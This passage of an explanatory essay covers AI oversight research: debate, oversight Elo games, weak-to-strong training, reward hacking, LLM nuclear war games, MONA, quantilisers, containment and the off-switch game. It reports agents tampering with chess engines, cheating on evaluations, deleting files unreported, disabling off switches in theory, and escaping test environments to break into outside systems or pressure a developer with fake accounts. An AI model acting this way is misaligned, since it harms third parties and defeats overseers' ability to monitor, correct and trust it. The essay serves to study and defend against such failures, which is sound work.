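In a second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were considerably stronger than those in the first. With time running short, the player followed a dishonest adviser's suggestion to take a piece, although the honest adviser called it a horrible blunder, and lost. The player had a good idea of who was lying and correctly identified both liars afterwards, whereas the player in the first game had won while trusting the wrong person.

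Two games are too few to show how well people resist bad advice, and the beginner's trouble with chess notation made the second game harder to interpret. Still, the games suggest that telling which adviser is honest is a separate problem from choosing a good move. Neither player had hours to test each claim, and when advisers disagree about a move, playing out the moves that follow is often the only reliable way to find out who is right.

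### Rating the overseer

Engels and colleagues measured oversight more systematically by having language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role, and compared these with the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences. They used the Chatbot Arena score as a measure of general ability.

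| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success against a system 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must identify the one hidden enemy among them | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the true side | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must spot hidden behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, the hiding side faster | 10.0% |
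| Wargames | A monitor must keep a simulated AI from escaping | Monitors improve, escaping AIs don't | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate means that the judge learned almost nothing useful from the argument, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. Debate appears to do far better than the other games because random play almost never succeeds in them.

The estimates in the last column already assume that overseers make the best use of a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Each step covers less of the gap, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

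Whether a chain helps depends on how much the game favours the overseer. The table below shows this for a system 400 points stronger than its overseer in general ability, assuming each extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides. The head start is the overseer's advantage when the two are equally capable.

| Overseer's head start | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
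|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

The chain makes oversight less likely to succeed when the overseer has no head start, because the overseer is more likely than not to fail at each step. With a large head start, two steps work slightly better than one, but adding more raises the overall risk of failure. Engels and colleagues conclude that people should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from greater ability than the overseen system does. Those conditions are probably easier to meet when catching a suspicious payment than when judging a ten-year business plan.

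Even 94% is low for a safeguard that has to work repeatedly. If each new generation of AI needed such a chain and any failure was permanent, the chance of avoiding failure would fall below half by the twelfth generation. Engels and colleagues point out that the US safety standard for nuclear reactors allows less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation.

These estimates are more useful for comparing forms of oversight than for predicting real failure rates. Engels and colleagues tested only single contests, then calculated the chains from straight lines fitted to the results, and those lines may not continue for stronger models. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest models barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest inspectors. More capable models were better at producing a hidden change that worked, but no better at getting a working change past the inspector.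 All the models were also told to play a deceiver, in games much simpler than real work. A system that had learned to deceive during training might behave quite differently.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

Debate is meant to improve the judge's verdicts, while weak-to-strong training is meant to produce a good system even though many of the verdicts will be wrong. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a test of this approach in 2023, with chess puzzles among the tasks. A small language model labels examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model trains on those labels. The small model stands in for people, and the larger one for a future system that knows more than they do.

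Researchers score the result by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best score − teacher's score)

The student's best score is the one it gets after training on correct answers. Suppose that score is 80% and the teacher gets 60% of questions right. If the student scores 70% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered half the gap between the two scores.

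A student can surpass its teacher because it already knows a great deal from its earlier training, and the teacher's labels mainly affect which of its abilities it uses. If the teacher's mistakes are scattered, no simple rule reproduces them, so the correct pattern is easier to learn. But if the teacher makes the same kind of mistake every time, the student can learn the mistake too. Go experts in 2015 would probably have marked many moves like AlphaGo's 37th as bad. A program trained on their labels could have learned to avoid such moves, however well it understood Go.

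In 2026 Anthropic gave this problem to AI agents, in the experiment mentioned earlier. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and recovered 97% for about $18,000.

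The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They spent a combined 800 hours on the problem, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would spend 112. The agents could also invent new methods and submit unlimited attempts for scoring. Still, at $22 an hour, companies can easily afford to give agents the extra time.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and recovered 68% of the gap. Another kept the examples whose labels best matched how the student already grouped similar cases, and recovered 75%. Both methods estimated which labels to trust without access to the correct answers.

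Not all of the methods worked outside the original experiment. The best one also did well on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then adapted a third method, which had originally recovered 78% of the gap, to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that their way of drawing out the larger model's knowledge was too crude, so the failure may not be fundamental. But Anthropic acknowledges that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the ones that most need oversight.

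Researchers can calculate how much of the gap a student recovers only if they have the correct answers, which they have in these tests because people can still judge the tasks. For decisions that no person can judge, nobody could tell whether a method had recovered 97% of the gap or 23%, and better methods won't change that. Researchers can at best develop a method on questions with known answers and hope that it works equally well on the others. Testing it on many kinds of question makes that hope more reasonable, but the mixed results on coding and at production scale are a reason for caution.

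The experiment itself required people to judge research that was better than their own. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect both to become harder if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to produce work that people can follow. They already had to check carefully, because the agents sometimes raised their scores without getting better at the task. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and when they changed the scoring setup to block them, the agents found others.

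## Winning by the score instead of the intention, in games and war simulations

The shortcuts that agents found in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment are examples of specification gaming, which means scoring well by the stated rule while defeating its purpose. It is also called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

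People want one thing, U, but reward a score, U′. They chose U′ because it usually agrees with U in ordinary cases. The two stop agreeing when a system searches hard enough to find unusual ways of raising U′.

### A measure that works until the search improves

Suppose a company wants an agent to solve customers' problems. It can't directly measure whether a problem is solved, so it rewards the agent for every case the agent closes. Its human staff work in three ways.

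| Policy | How often staff use it | Cases closed per hour (U′) | Problems solved per hour (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work through each case from scratch | 70% | 10 | 8 |
| Look for a known solution first | 29.9% | 15 | 13 |
| Close cases without reading them | 0.1% | 30 | 0 |

The policy with the highest U′ solves no problems. A manager who checked the records would still conclude that U′ was an excellent measure, because in 99.9% of the staff's work, closing more cases is associated with solving more problems.

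How much this matters depends on how hard the agent searches. The table gives the average results for an agent that samples policies at the rates staff use them, then adopts the one with the highest U′.

| Policies sampled | Cases closed per hour | Problems solved per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 12.7 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 11.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.5 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 30.0 | 0.0 |

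Going from one sample to ten improves both numbers, because with ten the agent nearly always finds the second policy and rarely finds the third. A company that tested the agent at this stage would have good evidence that more optimisation helps. With 10,000 samples the agent is almost certain to find the third policy, and the measured score is the best yet, so someone who looks only at U′ never sees a problem.

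### A boat race and a chess match

In the best-known case, OpenAI trained a program in 2016 to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. People hit the targets on their way to the finish, so the score seemed a reasonable measure of racing well. The program instead found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way round the course, yet its score was on average about 20% higher than that of human players.

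The boat stayed within the rules of its game, but some language models have tried to cheat at chess. In 2025, Palisade Research told language models to win a match against Stockfish and gave them access to the computer running it. Without any hint from the researchers, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the match in 37% of games and succeeded in 6%, while DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not trained to reason at length before acting, tried only after being told that normal play would not work.

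These conditions gave the models an unusually strong incentive to cheat, because they had no realistic chance of beating Stockfish honestly. A person told to win a chess match doesn't also need to be told to leave the opponent's pieces alone. The models arguably followed the instruction to win, but it relied on an understanding of chess matches that they either lacked or didn't act on.

### How often agents cheat

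By late 2026, companies and institutes were routinely measuring cheating. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

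| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models have the lowest cheating rates, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. How developers train a model probably matters a great deal. The exact ranking is less reliable because the estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

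A low rate can still mean a lot of cheating. If a company gave GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 tasks a day and it cheated as often as it did in Gray Swan's tests, the company would have 80 cases a day to find.

Rates also depend heavily on the task. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, models search for a hidden piece of text, and going outside set limits counts as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. When asked afterwards, most of the models would not admit to doing anything wrong, so asking a model is a poor way to check its work.

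Telling agents not to cheat helps. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without a warning, they cheated 33.0% of the time. An instruction that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced this to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when warned, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the systems that ran the test. Cheating also made the models look much more capable than they were. Without a warning, they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly.

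Catching an agent's cheating may not be enough if other agents can see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* describes 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. After seeing a cheat that was accepted, 94% did. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated.

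The cheating also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a fresh problem with no shared work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A reviewer who rejects a bad solution but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore be teaching them to cheat.

### Wiener's war-game machine

In most of these tests, the worst outcome is a false result or a deleted file. Wiener's example of a badly chosen score was a learning machine that decides when to fire a country's missiles. Such a machine needs experience, but Wiener pointed out that fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. The methods of war would also change before the machine had learned from them. Its makers would therefore have to train it on war games, as armies already trained their officers.

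A war game needs rules for deciding who has won. Those rules become U′, so the machine could win under them with a strategy that would lose the country in a real war. In the customer-service example, the company can eventually compare cases closed with problems solved. A country can't check its scoring rules against a real nuclear war in the same way, because the first one might leave no chance to correct them.

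### Language models as national leaders

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run invented countries, eight in each simulation. Most of the models escalated conflicts, and some entered arms races that occasionally ended in nuclear strikes. The escalation was often sudden, with no reliable pattern.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

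In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones aimed at military targets. The table's first three columns of figures include games that models played against themselves, but the win totals do not.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
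| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident in the simulation made its action more extreme than the one it had chosen. Its choices were already drastic, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

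GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suggests that training it to avoid harmful answers had given it a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. But the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, which may account for some of the difference.

No model in any game chose any of the eight options that gave something up, which ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Nuclear threats did not work very well, since the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action.

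The scoring rule may explain much of this. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, with some restrictions on strategic threats. A large enough territorial lead won the game outright. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the rules counted a game as mutual destruction only if both leaders chose all-out war on the same turn. Two games ended exactly at the deadline with a winning nuclear strike, an almost literal example of Wiener's victory on points.

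Payne's results are therefore weak evidence that language models are inclined towards nuclear war, but better evidence that they will pursue a score that rewards escalation, even when doing so kills enormous numbers of people in the story. The models weren't told that only territory mattered, and a leader who cared about national survival could have given some up. But the models could see how territory had changed on earlier turns, and they often gave this as their reason for escalating.

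### Role-play and real command

How a model plays a leader in a text game may be weak evidence of how it would behave in a real command post. Payne gave the models characters to play as well as a situation. One leader was unpredictable, ambitious and willing to take risks, and some scenarios included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again". A model that escalates in response may only be continuing the story it was given. No people played the same game, so nobody knows how often human players would have used nuclear weapons under these rules.

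A different format produces very different numbers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, but in only 1.9% of answers.

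Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. But even if a leader had a 1.9% chance of using them on each of 16 turns, that leader would use them in only about 26% of games. This comparison is rough because the models differed and Payne's crises worsened over time, but it suggests that the rules and the build-up of the crisis matter at least as much as any general tendency in the models.

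The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation questions even though only the order of the options changed. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the models choose nuclear options more often.

This instability weakens any claim about what a model would do in a particular crisis, but it also makes the model a poor adviser on nuclear weapons, because its recommendation can change when someone asks again. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions about using these weapons. Jensen and colleagues point out that language models could still influence the assessments and options those people receive. If every option a leader received came from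 a system rewarded for winning war games, human approval would come too late to undo the scoring's influence on those options.

### Staying close to human play

Better measures of U would be the most direct solution, but people often don't have one. Another approach is to keep U′ and limit how far the system can go in pursuing it. One way is to penalise the system for behaving differently from people:

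maximise E[R] − β × KL(policy, human policy)

E[R] is the expected reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities differ from those of human players. It is the sum, over all actions, of the policy's probability for the action times the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the human one. It's zero if the two policies are identical and grows quickly if the system often does things people almost never do.

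The best policy under this rule gives each action a probability proportional to:

human probability × e^(R ÷ β)

The same kind of penalty keeps game programs from cycling through the same strategies, but here the reference policy is human play. The table shows how it applies to the customer-service agent.

| β | Chance of closing cases unread | Cases closed per hour | Problems solved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
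| No penalty | 100% | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 83.5% | 27.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 13.3 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| Copies staff exactly | 0.1% | 11.5 | 9.5 |

A β of 5 gives the best result in the table, but the company couldn't discover this from the number of cases closed, which is highest with no penalty at all. The company would need to check some cases by hand to choose β well.

Penalizing a program for departing from human play has worked in Diplomacy, partly because the game requires cooperation. An earlier program that learned entirely from self-play did very well in a two-player version, but in the full game its conventions didn't fit those of human-like players. In 2022 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues used this penalty to train a program called Diplodocus. They entered two versions of it in a 200-game tournament of Diplomacy without conversation, against 62 people. Both averaged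 higher scores than every person who played more than two games, and they came first and third in the Elo ratings. Cicero, a program that negotiated in ordinary language, used the same kind of penalty when planning its moves.

Diplodocus's results don't suggest that staying close to human play weakened it much, because a player who depends on others gains from behaving in ways they understand. The penalty would weaken a program more in Go. AlphaGo's move 37, for example, had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Suppose a program must choose between a move that unlikely and the usual human move, the reward is the chance of winning, and β is 0.01. The program will choose the unlikely move more than half the time only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 9 percentage points, which is far more than most brilliant moves gain.

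More generally, the expected reward given up is at most β times the natural logarithm of 1 ÷ p, where p is the human probability of the highest-scoring action. Even a fairly strong penalty therefore won't prevent a fraudulent action if its reward is high enough, unless people never take that action. In that case, its human probability is zero, and the policy never chooses it, whatever the reward.

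### Approving each step

Some cheating takes several steps, each of which earns nothing until the last. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this by crediting an early action with the rewards that follow:

credit for this step = reward now + expected later rewards

In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgement of the step:

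credit for this step = reward now + overseer's approval

The system is myopic because it gains nothing in training from setting up a future reward. The overseer still looks ahead and approves steps that seem likely to be useful, but must do so before seeing the results.

Suppose an agent first writes a test for a program and then writes the program, earning a reward of 1 if the program passes. The program has a 100% chance of passing an easy test and a 60% chance of passing a demanding one. Ordinary training favours the easy test, because its expected reward is 1.0 rather than 0.6. Under MONA, a reviewer rates the test before the agent writes the program, perhaps giving the easy one 0.2 and the demanding one 0.9. Training then favours the demanding test, whatever reward the program later earns.

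Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a programming task much like this one, a loan-assessment task and a simple grid world. In the grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, while with MONA it learned the intended behaviour. On the programming task, ordinary training kept raising the measured reward after the quality of the work had begun to fall, and MONA avoided this. MONA prevented the cheating without requiring the researchers to be able to detect it.

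MONA prevents an AI from discovering good plans that its overseer can't recognise in advance. Experts who had to approve each of AlphaGo's moves would probably have trained it not to play move 37. Losing such moves makes an AI seriously weaker at a game, but a company might gladly accept that limitation in a task where a strange plan could do irreversible damage.

The method also doesn't prevent cheating that fits into a single step. If an agent earns an immediate reward for closing a case unread, the approval for that step has to be low enough to outweigh the reward. Because approval is itself a score, an agent could also learn to write steps that look more useful than they are.

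### Choosing at random among good actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a simpler limit in 2016. A quantiliser ranks the actions people might take by U′, keeps the top share q, and picks one at random, in proportion to how often people choose it. With q at 10%, it acts as a person does in the best tenth of their choices, as judged by U′.

For the customer-service agent, the top 10% is made up of the 0.1% of the time when staff close cases unread and the 9.9% when they look for a known solution. The quantiliser therefore has a 1% chance of choosing the bad policy.

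| Share kept (q) | Chance of closing cases unread | Cases closed per hour | Problems solved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 1% | 15.2 | 12.9 |
| 1% | 10% | 16.5 | 11.7 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 30.0 | 0.0 |

At 10%, the quantiliser solves more problems than any of the penalised policies in the earlier table. A very high U′ puts an action in the top group but doesn't make it more likely than the others there, whereas under the KL penalty an action's probability keeps rising with its reward.

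A quantiliser is therefore at most 1 ÷ q times as likely as a person to take any given action, so its expected harm can't exceed 1 ÷ q times the harm people would cause. If q is 10%, the limit is ten times. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

In 2019 Ryan Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, two about controlling simple machines and one based on video pinball. Each task had a reward that differed from the true goal. Quantilisers did better than the alternatives tested, including imitating the demonstrations and maximising the reward. Carey also found that their advantage depends on decent demonstrations and a reward that overestimates performance. If the reward underestimates performance, either imitation or full optimisation offers a better guarantee.

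However, a quantiliser can do no better than people occasionally do. It could never have played as well as AlphaGo Zero, which became strong by learning from its own games instead of people's. The guarantee also weakens quickly over a series of decisions. If the system quantilises at 10% on each of three steps, a harmful sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely as it is for a person. Ranking whole plans avoids this multiplication, but people have produced far fewer examples of complete plans than of single steps.

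In a nuclear crisis, following human precedent would be much more cautious than maximising territory. As Payne notes, no country has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers. A quantiliser or a KL-penalised system based on that record would never use them, no matter how many points that earned. It would probably lose many of Payne's games, as GPT-5.2 did when it held back. But the record covers only 80 years, and Payne warns that it may make human restraint look more dependable than it is, because every crisis in it ended without nuclear war.

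## Containment and the off switch

Containment limits what a system can do, whereas penalties and quantilisers limit what it tries to do. Containment should therefore protect people even when the system's purpose is wrong. If containment fails, people can still switch the system off, provided that they notice in time and the system hasn't disabled the switch.

### What containment has to block

A system with network access can reach other people's computers. If it can also copy its own files, it may keep running elsewhere after its owners switch off the original. If it can communicate with people, it may persuade or trick them into doing what it can't do itself.

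Influence through people is the hardest of these to block, because no computer setting prevents it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts during a UK AI Security Institute test to pressure a real developer into approving harmful code. Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have recognised that they were being tested, which would make their good behaviour much less reassuring.

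A perfectly sealed system would be safe but useless, because nobody could receive its answers. Once people act on an answer, the system affects the world. Suppose a company lets an otherwise sealed system answer only yes or no. Twenty questions allow about a million possible sets of answers, so the system can still strongly influence which strategy the company adopts. Allowing fewer answers reduces this influence but also makes the system less useful.

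Some answers are safer than others because people can use them without trusting the system. For example, a sealed system could be allowed to output only formal proofs, which a simple program would accept or reject, so nobody would have to read the system's arguments. No such program exists for checking advice on business strategy.

### Why no procedure can recognise every harmful program

Another idea is to inspect each program before it runs and allow it only if it will do no harm. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that no general procedure can do this.

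Their proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction.

The argument about harm has four steps.

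1. Suppose a procedure called Harm always finishes, and always answers correctly whether a given program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches its harmful step only if T stops. It is therefore harmful if T stops on I, and harmless if T runs forever.
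4. Applying Harm to the new program would reveal whether T stops. No procedure can do that for every T and I, so Harm can't exist.

Rice's theorem extends this to any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people may therefore be unable to tell whether a program is superintelligent, let alone whether it is dangerous.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that correctly classifies every program as harmful or harmless. Engineers can still use a checker that approves only the programs it can prove safe. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs, so it would be useful in practice only if some useful programs could pass.

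Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply and thought that too few programs could be verified. They argued that formal verification, mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, worked only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A machine that helps with epidemics or poverty would need the state of the world as its input. Their argument is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the theorem.

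A problem with no general solution can still have solutions in the cases people care about, as one of their own examples has since shown. They mentioned about 40 tiny programs that people believed, but had not been able to prove, would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of them with a computer-checked proof.

Engineers can also verify the container instead of the system inside it. An operating system protects a file by denying programs permission to delete it, without predicting which ones will try. Similarly, a proof that a container has no route to the internet can hold whatever the system inside does.

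A bigger difficulty is defining harm. The theorem defines harm as a single step that a program either reaches or doesn't, but in the world it depends on what people do with an answer and how others react. Engineers can prove that a program never opens a network connection, but nobody can write an equally exact specification for "gives no harmful advice".

### A machine with a reason to leave the switch alone

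A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no wish to survive, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined whether the machine's uncertainty about its goal could remove this reason.

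In their game, a machine aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the person. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer, by proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −20. If the person always judges correctly, the expected values are:

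act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switch off: 0

defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for the machine than acting without asking or switching itself off, because the person allows a good action and stops a bad one. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

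The result depends on the person's competence. If the person makes the wrong choice 30% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.3 × (−20) = 1.8 and is still the best option. At 50%, deferring is worth −1, and the machine does better to switch itself off. Deferring and switching off are worth the same at an error rate of about 43%.

It also depends on how uncertain the machine is. In the table, the two possible values of U stay the same, and only the machine's confidence that the action is good changes.

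| Chance the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 30% of the time | Highest error rate at which deferring is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 1.8 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4.4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 5.7 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2% |

A machine that is 99% sure its action is right defers only to someone who is almost never wrong. Sometimes the machine is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

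They also derive a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here, s measures how strongly the person's decisions respond to the action's real value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. If the person presses the switch at random, s is zero and the machine can't gain by deferring.

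### Objections to the off-switch game

The most serious weakness is that the machine relies on its own estimate of how likely it is to be right. KataGo put its chance of winning above 99% in games it was about to lose. A machine that was equally overconfident about what people want would calculate that it should bypass them, and this is when they would most need the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which changes the game so that the person can send the machine messages, also finds that the machine has less reason to defer when it is too certain and knows that the person is irrational.

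Making every machine very uncertain wouldn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a machine less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. General agents have an enormous number of possible actions.

The original model also assumes, optimistically, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers both this and the bell curve typically unrealistic, and works out the machine's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors. A person who oversees a stronger system may even make more mistakes when more is at stake, because the most consequential decisions can be the hardest to judge, as AlphaGo's move 37 was.

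In the game, the machine can learn what the person wants only by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

Finally, the game assumes that the machine's goal is already to do what is best for the person. Developers train today's agents largely on rewards, and nobody has a reliable way to give them that goal. An agent whose only goal is a high test score has no reason to treat a person's use of the off switch as information about anything except a lower score.

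### Agents that got out of their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

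Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found those answers. The grader did not check this, so the further hacking did not raise their scores.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents refused to join because they considered it unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

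OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time. An internal team had noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know what this meant. They rebuilt the affected system, the tests resumed, and agents soon regained internet access. Wiener had described this situation, in which people have a working off switch but no signal for when to use it. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

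The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

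Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident that the first search had missed, and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model's actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

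In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the models said they were in a simulation, which this time was true.

Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on the differences between the year's incidents. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected tests to the internet, and the UK institute had deliberately allowed access. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin said.

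### What the companies and investigators did next

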